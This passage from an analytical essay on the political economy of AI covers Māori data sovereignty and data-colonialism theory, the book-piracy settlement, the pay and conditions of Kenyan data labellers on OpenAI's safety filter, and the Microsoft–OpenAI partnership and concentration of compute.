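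Local control also affected which version of the model was released. In the far north, native speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h" but still write "wh". One new version had a lower error rate but sometimes spelled words as they were pronounced, turning *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which is meaningless. Te Hiku's language specialists would not release it, although a company that judged the model only by its average error rate would have. The engineers suspected that 930 hours of added English had caused the problem, and they fixed it partly by adding about 90 hours of recordings from around the country.

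### Colonialism defined by its function

The media and communication scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias set out the general theory in two 2019 works, the article *Data Colonialism* and the book *The Costs of Connection*. They define colonialism by its function, rather than using it as a metaphor. That function is to appropriate resources on a large scale while treating them as free for the taking. European empires did this to land, minerals and labour, and Couldry and Mejias argue that companies now do it to daily life.

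Couldry and Mejias say the process starts with *data relations*, arrangements in which people do ordinary things in ways that produce data for somebody else. A courier who gets every job through an app, for example, cannot work without leaving a record. Companies then treat the records as a raw material that had no owner until someone collected it, much as colonisers treated inhabited land as unowned. Couldry and Mejias compare terms of service to the *Requerimiento*, a demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read out in Spanish to people who did not understand the language.

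Their later book, *Data Grab* (2024), pays more attention to how the takers justify themselves. Empires claimed to bring civilisation, while technology companies promise convenience and scientific progress. The book borrows four verbs from strategy games to describe how colonisers operate: explore, expand, exploit and exterminate. The first three suit a technology company fairly well, but "exterminate" is much harder to apply.

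The theory is more useful than Zuboff's for understanding AI training because it is not limited to behavioural surplus. OpenAI gave Whisper away and sold no predictions about Māori speakers, so Zuboff's theory would explain little about this case. Couldry and Mejias would ask why OpenAI could treat the recordings as available for training.

### Rich countries and poor countries

Couldry and Mejias argue that data colonialism affects almost everyone who uses a phone, including people in California. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane makes a narrower claim in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), that Western technology companies are gaining power over African societies by presenting their products as solutions to social problems. One example is Facebook's project to map where people live across Africa, which made a foreign company an authority on the continent's population. Birhane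 also warns that imported software can suit local needs poorly, crowd out local products and leave countries dependent on foreign suppliers.

*Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, also focuses on inequality between regions. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Png was at Oxford. They use the concept of *coloniality*, the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. Their examples include companies that try out risky systems in countries with weaker legal protection, as the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica did during elections in Kenya and Nigeria. They want AI researchers to learn from the people affected instead of only instructing them. Their proposals mostly concern how researchers work and would leave the ownership of companies like DeepMind unchanged.

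The two kinds of theory support different policies. If data colonialism affects everyone equally, a strong privacy law in each country might be enough. If rich countries impose it on poor ones, such laws would still leave Kenya dependent on American software. The concept of coloniality fits Te Hiku's case better than a division between rich and poor countries does, because it can also describe unequal power inside a former colony. New Zealand is rich, and Māori are a minority of about 17 per cent within it.

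### Violence, copying and the state

Colonial rule rested on conquest, slavery and massacre, and technology companies do not kill people who refuse their terms of service. Couldry and Mejias reply that violence was a means of appropriation and that companies now have other means, such as contracts and people's dependence on a few platforms. This reply makes their definition consistent but leaves out much of what made colonialism so terrible. Someone who accepts the definition can still object that the word "colonialism" makes data collection sound worse than it is. The reply is more convincing for Māori, because earlier violence helped make their language rare and left many of them without the money to build their own technology.

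A second objection is that data can be copied. When settlers took a field, its owners could no longer farm it, but Te Hiku still has every recording it made, though it can lose control and income. Suppose a broadcaster would have paid Te Hiku $10,000 a year for transcription but gets nearly the same service from Whisper for free. Te Hiku loses $10,000 a year and the broadcaster saves the same amount. If the broadcaster is also Māori, the community as a whole has lost no money, though it may have lost the jobs and skills that the income would have paid for. Land seizures rarely had such a benefit for the people who lost the land.

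Copying can also damage the language itself. Duncan and colleagues worry that anyone can reproduce the mistakes in public datasets. The Waikato report warns that "ChatGPT reo", machine-written Māori that is grammatical but culturally wrong, could displace the real language. A language with tens of thousands of fluent speakers is much more vulnerable to this than English. Neither work measures how far this has happened, so the danger is plausible but unproven.

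Governments, including those of former colonies, also collect data on a vast scale. India's Aadhaar identity system holds the fingerprints or iris scans of more than a billion people. Couldry and Mejias's theory can account for this because it covers governments as well as companies, and many government systems depend on private suppliers. Government data collection is a bigger problem for anyone who assumes that only foreign companies take data.

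Data collected by the state can also help the people it describes. New Zealand's 2018 census missed nearly a third of Māori, and the statistics office had to fill the gap from other government records. Kukutai describes how tribes used vaccination rates to decide which neighbourhoods to visit during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those tribes wanted more access to government data about their members. Their experience supports Te Hiku's argument about who controls data, but it weakens any suggestion that collecting data is itself colonial.

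### Who can give permission for a language?

Lionbridge offered speakers money, and those who accepted would have given their consent. Te Hiku's team called this theft in ITU's *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages*. Calling it theft requires believing that a language belongs to a people and that an individual may not sell it alone. But it is hard to say who represents Māori as a people. Te Hiku answers to five northern tribes, while Māori speakers live all over the country.

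The Waikato computer scientist Te Taka Keegan built an artificial voice from recordings of a woman named Katipa. Ordinary intellectual property rules would make the voice hers, but in Māori terms it belongs to the collective, according to Telkom University's *Māori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026). Keegan did not release the model publicly and began talks with Katipa's three tribes about its guardianship. Google helped fund the work without attaching conditions or claiming a stake.

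Google has also accepted a form of guardianship for one of its own products. In 2026 it introduced a Google Maps voice that pronounces Māori place names correctly, working with the Māori Language Commission, a public body. According to Google's *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand*, the commission will at first be the guardian of the word list. Place names are a small part of a language, and this is Google's own account, but the arrangement shows that a large company can negotiate with a Māori institution when it wants to.

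Some Māori object to how Te Hiku presents the problem. Karaitiana Taiuru, who writes on Māori data and technology, argues that Māori may be the worst offenders in commercialising the language, for example through an online dictionary that charges its users. In his view, nobody complains until a Māori-owned business is under threat. Te Hiku has a commercial interest in keeping competitors out, which is a reason to ask whether the benefits reach Māori outside the organisation, though it does not make Te Hiku's argument wrong.

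### Scraped books

Books are a useful comparison because they already have owners under copyright law. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and a group of authors sued. In June 2025 the American judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was *fair use*, an exception that allows some copying without permission. He also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying and scanning printed books, but held that the exception did not cover building a permanent library from pirated copies.

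Anthropic then agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works, to be shared between authors and publishers. The settlement, which received preliminary approval in September 2025, covers only past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training. To qualify, a book had to be registered with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits. This excluded many foreign authors, who had less reason to register their books in the United States.

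Courts have since taken different positions. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another American judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm. But Chhabria thought training on books without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing works. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that an image model made by Stability AI was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. A week later, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics and that this infringed copyright.

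The Anthropic case partly supports Couldry and Mejias. The company treated millions of books as free to take, and Alsup's ruling would let it train on a book for the price of one copy. Chhabria's reasoning also answers the objection that copying takes nothing away, because an author can keep a manuscript and still lose readers. But the authors had property rights, lawyers and a court that made a powerful company pay, which most colonised peoples did not. A definition of colonialism that puts a bestselling American novelist in the same position as a Māori elder misses a large difference in power. The narrower theories account for this difference better, and the settlement's registration rule illustrates it by showing how much compensation can depend on access to a particular country's legal system.

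### Sharing the gains afterwards

Safety researchers have written very little about who owns training data. When they study this data, they mostly focus on its contents, asking for example whether removing papers on dangerous viruses would make a model less useful to a terrorist. Their work on fairness between rich and poor is usually about the wealth that advanced AI might later create.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn argue that everyone should get a share of the wealth from superintelligent AI because everyone is exposed to the risks of creating it. The windfall clause, a proposed commitment by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits, would also distribute gains after they are made. By the paper's reasoning, a Māori speaker deserves a share because AI could harm her, whether or not any company used her voice.

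This approach would help people who have produced hardly any data, and nobody would have to work out what each recording or book contributed to a model. Paying contributors individually might achieve little. If a company divided $1 billion equally among 500 million people whose writing it had used, each would receive $2.

Te Hiku asked for the right to set conditions before anyone used the recordings, and to refuse companies that would not meet them. A share of the profits would not give it that right, and would depend on a company making profits and keeping its promise. The safety field's concept of an externality could cover part of the problem, since bad language software may harm Māori speakers who never bought it. Safety researchers have rarely applied the concept this way, and if they did, the aim would still be to protect the speakers from harm, whereas Te Hiku wants them to decide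 what gets built.

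## Kenyan data workers and the critique of labour extraction

*Data work* is the paid labour of labelling, rating, filtering or producing the data on which companies train AI systems. The people in Nairobi who labelled text for ChatGPT's safety filter had taken the job and received wages, so the complaint is about the terms on which they worked. Their case differs from that of Māori speakers whose recordings a company may have used without asking. Political-economy critics call arrangements like the one in Nairobi *extraction*, meaning that someone takes value from people who have little say over the terms and receive little of the return.

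### What the workers did for OpenAI

GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT, was trained on hundreds of billions of words from the internet and sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist text. OpenAI needed labelled examples to train a second program to detect such text. From November 2021 it sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. Some passages described child sexual abuse, murder, torture or suicide in detail. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a Time magazine investigation, made the arrangement public, drawing on internal documents, payslips and interviews with four of the workers.

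About three dozen people worked in three teams covering sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Three of them told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the figure was 70. Passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A worker would have just over two minutes per passage with a target of 250 and nearly eight with a target of 70.

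All four interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions. They could attend counselling, but said the sessions were unhelpful, and also rare because of the pressure to get through more text. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions, while Sama said individual sessions were also available. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. OpenAI also said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty.

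In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project, collecting images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, or about 56 cents each, and some were listed in a billing document under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said that it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Within weeks Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months before the contracts were due to end, but its employees say managers told them the reason was bad publicity. Three days after Time published an article by Perrigo on Sama's Facebook moderators, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the OpenAI work would wind down.

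### Who received the $12.50?

OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. The most junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and the analysts who checked their work could earn up to $2. Workers therefore received between 10.6 and 16 per cent of the contract price. Sama gave a higher range of $1.46 to $3.74, or 12 to 30 per cent, but declined to say which jobs paid the most.

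The difference between the $12.50 hourly rate and workers' take-home pay was not all profit. Sama said that the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, and the salaries of team leaders and analysts. Some of the difference was tax on wages. Sama may also have paid workers for hours that it could not bill. OpenAI valued the partnership at about $150,000, which buys 12,000 hours at $12.50. That is 333 hours for each of 36 workers, or 37 nine-hour shifts, although the work lasted about four months. Either the teams were often below full strength or their members spent much of their paid time on something other than billable labelling. Sama did not disclose its actual costs, so its profit cannot be calculated.

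Even an exact profit figure would cover only Sama, the intermediary. Critics are more interested in OpenAI's valuation, which the company was reportedly discussing with investors at $29 billion when Perrigo's article appeared. But the filter was only one of many things that made ChatGPT valuable, and there is no accepted way to calculate its share of that valuation.

### From ghost work to the extraction machine

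The best-known name for hidden online labour comes from *Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, both of Microsoft Research. They studied people in the United States and India who did small tasks that software could not finish, such as checking that a driver's selfie matched the photograph on file. They argue that automation keeps producing this kind of work. Once software can handle one task, engineers give it a harder one, and people deal with the cases it gets wrong. Many of the workers they met valued choosing their own hours, so Gray and Suri want to improve the work rather than end it, with benefits that workers keep from job to job.

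Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) describes AI as an extractive industry that consumes minerals, energy and data as well as human effort, so it discusses lithium mines and Amazon warehouses alongside data labelling. The book shows the physical supply chain clearly but is less helpful in explaining why a labeller in Nairobi earns $1.32 an hour instead of $5.

Three months before the Sama story, Williams, Miceli and Gebru (2022), in *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, urged AI ethics researchers to put workers' organising across borders at the centre of their field. They also argued that talk of superintelligent machines distracts people from harms already happening. James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant develop the economic side of the argument in *Feeding the Machine* (2024), which calls AI an "extraction machine" that turns labour, data and natural resources into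 profit for the companies at the top. They look closely at outsourcing companies that have offices, managers and daily targets. Sama fits this description better than the one in *Ghost Work*, because its labellers already had an employer and a salary. Portable benefits would have done little about their targets or the content they labelled.

### Why pay stays low

Fairwork, an Oxford-based project that assesses employers and that Graham directs, published *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025) after the death of a woman who moderated TikTok videos for the contractor Teleperformance in Kenya. In it, Fairwork explains that outsourcing companies push their staff to work faster because they compete for contracts and may lose them if they do not deliver a lot of work quickly. Outsourcing also divides responsibility, as when OpenAI referred questions about pay and counselling to Sama.

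Many online platforms pay by the task instead of by the hour, so workers earn less during slow periods. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers, quotes a labour organiser who had seen a platform offer 30 cents for 1,000 tasks. At that rate, a worker would have to finish a task every 3.6 seconds to earn 30 cents an hour. Women in the survey did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month. Sama paid its labellers monthly salaries, with commission for speed and accuracy, so their pay was less at risk during slow periods.

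The market for data work also has few buyers and many sellers. When Meta ended a contract with Sama in April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). An organiser quoted in Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association* says that employers can replace anyone who leaves because they "already have someone in the pipeline".

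Economists would distinguish two explanations for low wages. A dominant buyer can hold wages below what the work is worth to it, in which case a higher legal minimum could raise pay without destroying jobs. But if wages are low because many people in many countries can do the work, a higher minimum in one country may drive the jobs elsewhere. Kenya shows signs of both. Meta was important enough for one decision to eliminate over a thousand jobs, but it could also move the work. According to *Kenya*, a report by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that investigates multinationals, Meta's moderation work went to Ghana after Kenyan moderators sued. This makes it hard for any single country to secure good conditions, and it resembles the race that Askell and colleagues describe, with governments cutting labour protection where companies would cut testing.

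Confidentiality makes bargaining harder still. OpenAI does not name its outsourcing companies, and moderators sign non-disclosure agreements. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, five moderators tried to learn more about these hidden networks by asking their employers for the personal data held on them. Sama gave one of them incomplete data, with only part of the non-disclosure agreement. Workers who cannot discuss a job struggle to compare wages or prove their experience to a new employer.

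Customers rarely know these workers exist. Williams and colleagues report that some start-ups, under pressure from investors, hired people to pretend to be chatbots. Shoppers who worry about coffee growers can look for a fair-trade label, but people who believe a chatbot is fully automatic have no reason to ask who filtered its training data.

### Were the workers better off with the job?

The usual defence is that data work pays more than the alternatives. The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, calculated that even the lowest-paid labeller on the OpenAI project earned the equivalent of about $2,850 a year, well above the Kenyan average, which it put at $1,979. BigDATAwire cites a 2018 BBC estimate that about three quarters of Sama's Kenyan workers lived in Kibera, a Nairobi slum where half the people were unemployed. The workers' reaction to losing the contract also supports the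 defence. When Sama told them it was cancelling the contract to protect them, they answered that the work "was a way to provide for our families". Some lost their jobs, while most moved to other projects and lost the bonus of about $70 a month for explicit content that had supplemented their basic salary of about $170.

But a national average is a poor guide to what these workers could have earned. The legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, more than most of the labellers took home, although minimum wages are normally set before tax. The defence also addresses only one of three separate charges that critics often group together as "exploitation".

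*Harm* means that the job damaged the worker. Four interviews cannot show how common this was among three dozen people. The evidence is stronger for Facebook's moderators in Nairobi, who watched videos of similar material. In December 2024 Robert Booth reported in the Guardian that a Kenyan psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in all 144 moderators who volunteered for assessment, out of 185 who were suing. The moderators had an interest in the result and there was no comparison group, but it would be surprising if so many diagnoses had nothing to do with the work. A better wage does not undo an injury, particularly one the worker did not foresee when accepting the job.

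*Exploitation* can occur even when both sides gain. Suppose a driver stranded in the desert pays a passing mechanic $5,000 for a repair that normally costs $100. The driver is better off with the repair, but most people would call the price unfair. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, in *Exploitation* (1996), proposed judging such prices against those in a competitive market. By this standard, a low wage is exploitative if a dominant buyer of labour causes it, but may not be if it results from a crowded labour market. Critics who think full-time work should cover the cost of living use a different standard. In a WageIndicator survey, 94 per cent of women and 72 per cent of men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and none of the women earned enough to cover both living costs and the expenses of their work. The sample was small and voluntary, and the researchers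 collected it during mass layoffs.

*Weak bargaining power* means that workers cannot get better terms by threatening to leave. It can cause the other two problems but is distinct from both. Comparing data workers with AI engineers provides the clearest evidence. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) attributes engineers' influence to scarce skills and high demand, which helped Google employees press the company to leave a Pentagon project in 2018. Kenyan moderators who complained had far less protection. A lawsuit described by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre alleges that Meta told Majorel, another contractor, not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama.

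Each charge needs a different remedy. Higher pay would not prevent the trauma of reading about torture, but limits on exposure and proper medical care would reduce the harm. A union could bargain for higher pay and these protections, if the client did not respond by moving the work elsewhere.

### Courts and worker associations

Kenyan workers have made more progress in court than their weak market position would suggest. Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued Sama and Meta over working conditions in May 2022, and 43 others followed in March 2023, according to *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026). Meta answered that it had not employed the moderators and did not do business in Kenya. The labour court disagreed, finding that Meta had real authority over the virtual workspace where they worked, according to Equidem's *Mass layoffs in Kenya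 raise serious concerns*. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed the cases, by then involving 185 people, to go to trial. The rulings mean that an outsourcing contract does not automatically protect the client, but they do not decide whether Meta mistreated anyone.

Two months later, the government introduced a bill to make outsourcing companies responsible for any claim by their employees. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* says this could protect workers, because a company like Sama could no longer say that somebody else had benefited from their labour. SOMO says the same clause would protect Meta, because workers could sue Sama but not its client. Both readings are accurate, but the second matters more to a worker who wins compensation from a contractor that has just lost its largest customer and may be unable to pay.

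President William Ruto told a public meeting in December 2024 that Sama had threatened to move to Uganda and that nobody would take the company to court again. The senator who drafted the bill said that "industry players" had asked for it. Meta denied lobbying for the change. A government can serve a company's interests without being asked, because it fears losing the jobs. Tech workers challenged the bill in court in September 2025, according to Nderi (2025), in *Kenya*. In July 2026, parliament was debating new definitions of "employee" and "employer" for outsourced and remote work.

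Workers have also organised. More than 150 moderators for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, formed a union in May 2023. The Data Labelers Association, whose president is the former labeller Joan Kinyua, had 1,100 members by June 2026. It has drawn up a model contract and a voluntary code for employers. One outsourcing company, CloudFactory, now offers contracts of three to six months on new projects. Though short, these are an improvement on earlier terms.

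The Data Workers' Inquiry, a project led by the sociologist Milagros Miceli, pays data workers in several countries to research their own workplaces and publish the findings. It takes its name from a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880. Kinyua's *Organizing Across Borders*, written for the Inquiry, recounts how the association began. Workers know about practices that non-disclosure agreements hide from outside researchers, but those who volunteer to document bad conditions may have had worse experiences than their colleagues.

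### Expert raters and AI feedback

By 2025 AI companies increasingly needed people who could judge a legal argument or a piece of medical advice. Mercor, an American company that recruits such experts, said in October 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. That was over sixty times what a junior labeller on the OpenAI project took home an hour. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off about 500 general annotators and planned to expand its team of specialists tenfold.

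AI models have also taken over some of the rating. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise its own answers using written principles, then used a model's judgements instead of human ones to train for harmlessness. Anthropic later cited workers' welfare as one advantage, because the older method could require people to read disturbing outputs.

These changes somewhat weaken the critique's claims about harm, because a model that labels descriptions of torture spares a person from reading them. But the work has not disappeared. *'A.I. Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan annotator who spent eight hours a day labelling pornography for an AI data company.

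The problem of bargaining power has mostly shifted, and it may have grown worse for general annotators, who now compete with software as well as with each other. A doctor who rates answers in the evening can stop and still have a career, but years of labelling photographs count for little with other employers. Expertise protects workers only partially. In September 2025, Wired reported that more than 200 people who rated Google's AI through contractors, some with advanced degrees, had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions. Well-paid experts are more likely to object that they sell their knowledge once to a company that can reuse it indefinitely, a grievance closer to the dispute over Māori recordings than to complaints about a wage of $1.32.

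### Raters as a noisy signal

Safety researchers helped to develop the method that made raters so important. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an OpenAI project whose techniques went into ChatGPT. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's answers to the same question. OpenAI then trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict their rankings, and adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors' job was different from that of the workers at Sama, who labelled toxic text.

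The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. The researchers fit the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if A scores one point more, it is about 73 per cent. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. The formula has no term for why raters disagree, so a disagreement caused by different values would look the same in the data as one caused by exhaustion or a misread question.

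Ouyang and colleagues took the quality of this signal seriously, choosing contractors partly for how well they agreed with the researchers. They warn that such a small group cannot represent everyone who will use the model. They also surveyed the contractors about their experience, and most of those who answered thought the pay was fair. But the survey appears in an appendix, while the main analysis concerns whose preferences the model learned and how reliably.

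Working conditions belong in that main analysis even for someone interested only in safety. A labeller with two minutes for a 1,000-word passage will probably make more mistakes than one with eight. At Sama, a worker who could not tell whether a story counted as sexual violence asked OpenAI for guidance, and the document that Perrigo saw records no reply. A lower quota or a prompt answer might have improved both the filter and the working conditions. Poor working conditions are hard to treat as an externality, because the worker is a party to the transaction and, in theory, could have bargained for better terms.

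The labour critique explains who was harmed in building ChatGPT's filter and who profited, but it gives much less attention to whether the filter worked or to the users who would have met abusive text without it. Fair treatment of workers also would not make every rating reliable. A rested, well-paid programmer can still approve a long piece of code that contains a hidden security flaw, and checking becomes harder as models produce work that fewer people can assess.

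## The Microsoft–OpenAI partnership and the critique of concentration

OpenAI was a powerful customer in Nairobi, but it depended on Microsoft for the computers that trained its models. Political-economy critics consider such dependence typical of the AI industry. They object to *concentration*, the control of a market or an essential input by a few companies. The input they write about most is *compute*, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models.

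### Investment, exclusivity and access

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. The FTC staff report published a year later, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), lists investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, and of $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. The staff withheld the names of the companies behind many of the partnership terms and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, agreed with only part of the report (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025).

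Much of Microsoft's investment took the form of credits for Azure, its cloud service, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft OpenAI partnership raises antitrust concerns, FTC says* (2025). FTC staff call this "circular spending" because the developer pays much of the investment back to the investor for computing. Anthropic promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud, more than Google had invested in Anthropic.

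Suppose a cloud company invests $100 million and the developer must spend $80 million of it on the investor's cloud. If providing that computing costs the investor $50 million, it has spent a net $70 million for a stake priced at $100 million and can also report $80 million in cloud sales. If the developer fails, the investor still has the servers, and one of the cloud companies noted in an internal document that it could resell the capacity or use it itself.

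The discount shrinks when computing capacity is scarce, because the investor could have rented the same servers to someone else for the full $80 million. Microsoft told its shareholders in July 2024 that it was short of AI capacity. OpenAI's credits therefore probably cost Microsoft more than the electricity and equipment needed to provide them.

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019, and in return it built a supercomputer for OpenAI alone. According to the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, OpenAI also owed Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue and a share of any future profits up to $92 billion. Because the 20 per cent applied to revenue rather than profit, OpenAI owed $2 billion on every $10 billion in sales even if it was losing money.

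Microsoft also gained access to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". The FTC staff found similar rights in more than one partnership. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive, and one planned to train its models on the output of its partner's models. Cloud companies could also see confidential information about the finances, customers and future hardware needs of partners they competed with.

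Microsoft had some influence over OpenAI's management too. One person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, and Microsoft later had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. FTC staff caution that companies varied in how much they used such rights.

### How the terms changed

The companies have loosened the arrangement in several steps. By mid-2025 OpenAI could use other companies' data centres but still had to sell access to its models through Azure. The companies made a new agreement after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive* gives its terms. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced a further agreement that ended the exclusivity.

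| | Before 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Azure only | OpenAI commits to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services | Azure remains the primary cloud, but OpenAI can sell its products on any cloud |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models | Broad rights to the technology | Access until 2032 | Access until 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's financial interest | Share of revenue, and of profits up to $92 billion | 27 per cent stake in the company | Stake continues; OpenAI pays a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total |

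Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in return no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling them. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had complained in a memo that the partnership limited the company's reach among business customers.

OpenAI had by then found another backer in Amazon. index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity* reports that Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion, and that OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud. This repeats the pattern of circular spending on a larger scale. OpenAI ended its dependence on one supplier by committing to another of the three largest cloud companies, so the change supports the critics'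 view of the industry more than their view of Microsoft.

### The argument that compute decides who leads

Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, argues that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and compute controlled by a few large companies, rather than from fundamental breakthroughs in technique. If so, a university or start-up with a clever idea cannot catch up without resources from one of those companies.

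The AI Now Institute developed this argument in its 2023 landscape report. It lists three advantages of the largest technology companies: more data about people's behaviour, more computing power, and support from governments that treat them as national assets in a contest with China. It describes AI start-ups as "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", because they rent its servers and generally compete to be bought by it. As an example of how companies use such control, it cites reports that Microsoft threatened to cut off customers' access to Bing search data if they used it to build rivals to GPT-4.

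The FTC documents support the claim about compute. One cloud company stated that the quality of results depended mostly on how much compute a developer could devote to training. According to another document, from 2023, a cloud company could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of capacity. Developers without large contracts waited months for chips. A general shortage could have caused these problems without anyone trying to weaken a competitor, and FTC staff treat deliberate restriction as a possibility to watch.

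Whittaker's argument underrates new techniques. In 2017, researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and larger computers alone would not have produced it. But Google could test it at scale and use it almost immediately, which supports Whittaker's broader point about who benefits from a discovery.

One response to concentration is to release *open-weight* models. Anyone can download the numbers that determine such a model's output, and anyone with suitable hardware can run or adapt it. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that such releases do little to spread power. Openness can make a system easier to inspect and build on, but few organisations can afford to train such a model from scratch, and those that adapt one usually need to rent servers. Developers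 also rely on free programming tools that large companies created, such as Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow.

Their argument applies best to training. A hospital that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers no longer depends on a cloud company for each answer, and the model's maker cannot raise the price or withdraw it. But the hospital still depends on whoever releases the next version.

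### Who does the research?

Concentration may also affect what people know about AI. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the shift from universities to companies in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023). Companies hired 21 per cent of new AI PhDs in 2004 and nearly 70 per cent in 2020. Their share of the largest models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. On a standard image-recognition test, company models were on average 29 times larger than university ones. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* restates the paper's main findings.

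Companies dominate the building of AI models much more than the publication of research. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024, while universities remained the leading source of the hundred most-cited papers. At ten leading conferences, the share of papers with a company co-author rose from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites evidence that papers with company authors receive about twice as many citations as others, though this could reflect better resources as well as undue influence.

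Thompson does not think strong company research is bad in itself. He told Eastwood, in *Study*, that it "means cheaper and better products and services". But he worries about work that serves the public but earns little, such as public health research. Independent checks may also suffer, because a researcher who wants to know whether a company's model is unfair may need another large model to compare it with, and universities can rarely afford to build one.

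Brookings recommends public funding for computing. The American plan for a national research service would have cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, whereas Google spent roughly $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory in 2019. Public funding could help many university projects, but if universities spend it on commercial cloud services, it will also increase the revenue of the companies whose influence it is meant to balance.

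### Company money and AI ethics

Whittaker thinks companies also shape the criticism they receive. In a passage that the sociologist Antonio Casilli shared on a mailing list, she accuses them of "funding and elevating their weakest critics", by which she means people who discuss AI ethics in the abstract and accept the industry's present form. She also objects to "AI bias bounties", which reward people for finding unfair results in software, because they treat discrimination as a programming error and make engineers the judges of it.

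Critics often call the use of ethics to improve a company's reputation *ethics washing*, but some Marxist scholars argue that companies gain more than a better reputation. They draw on the economist Cecilia Rikap, who describes how a dominant company can direct research by universities and smaller firms without owning them. The company sets the questions, funds some of the work and turns the results into its own products. On this view, AI ethics is another research network that dominant companies direct. Its researchers look for ways to make profitable systems acceptable, so they tend to propose measures that a company can adopt without changing how it earns money.

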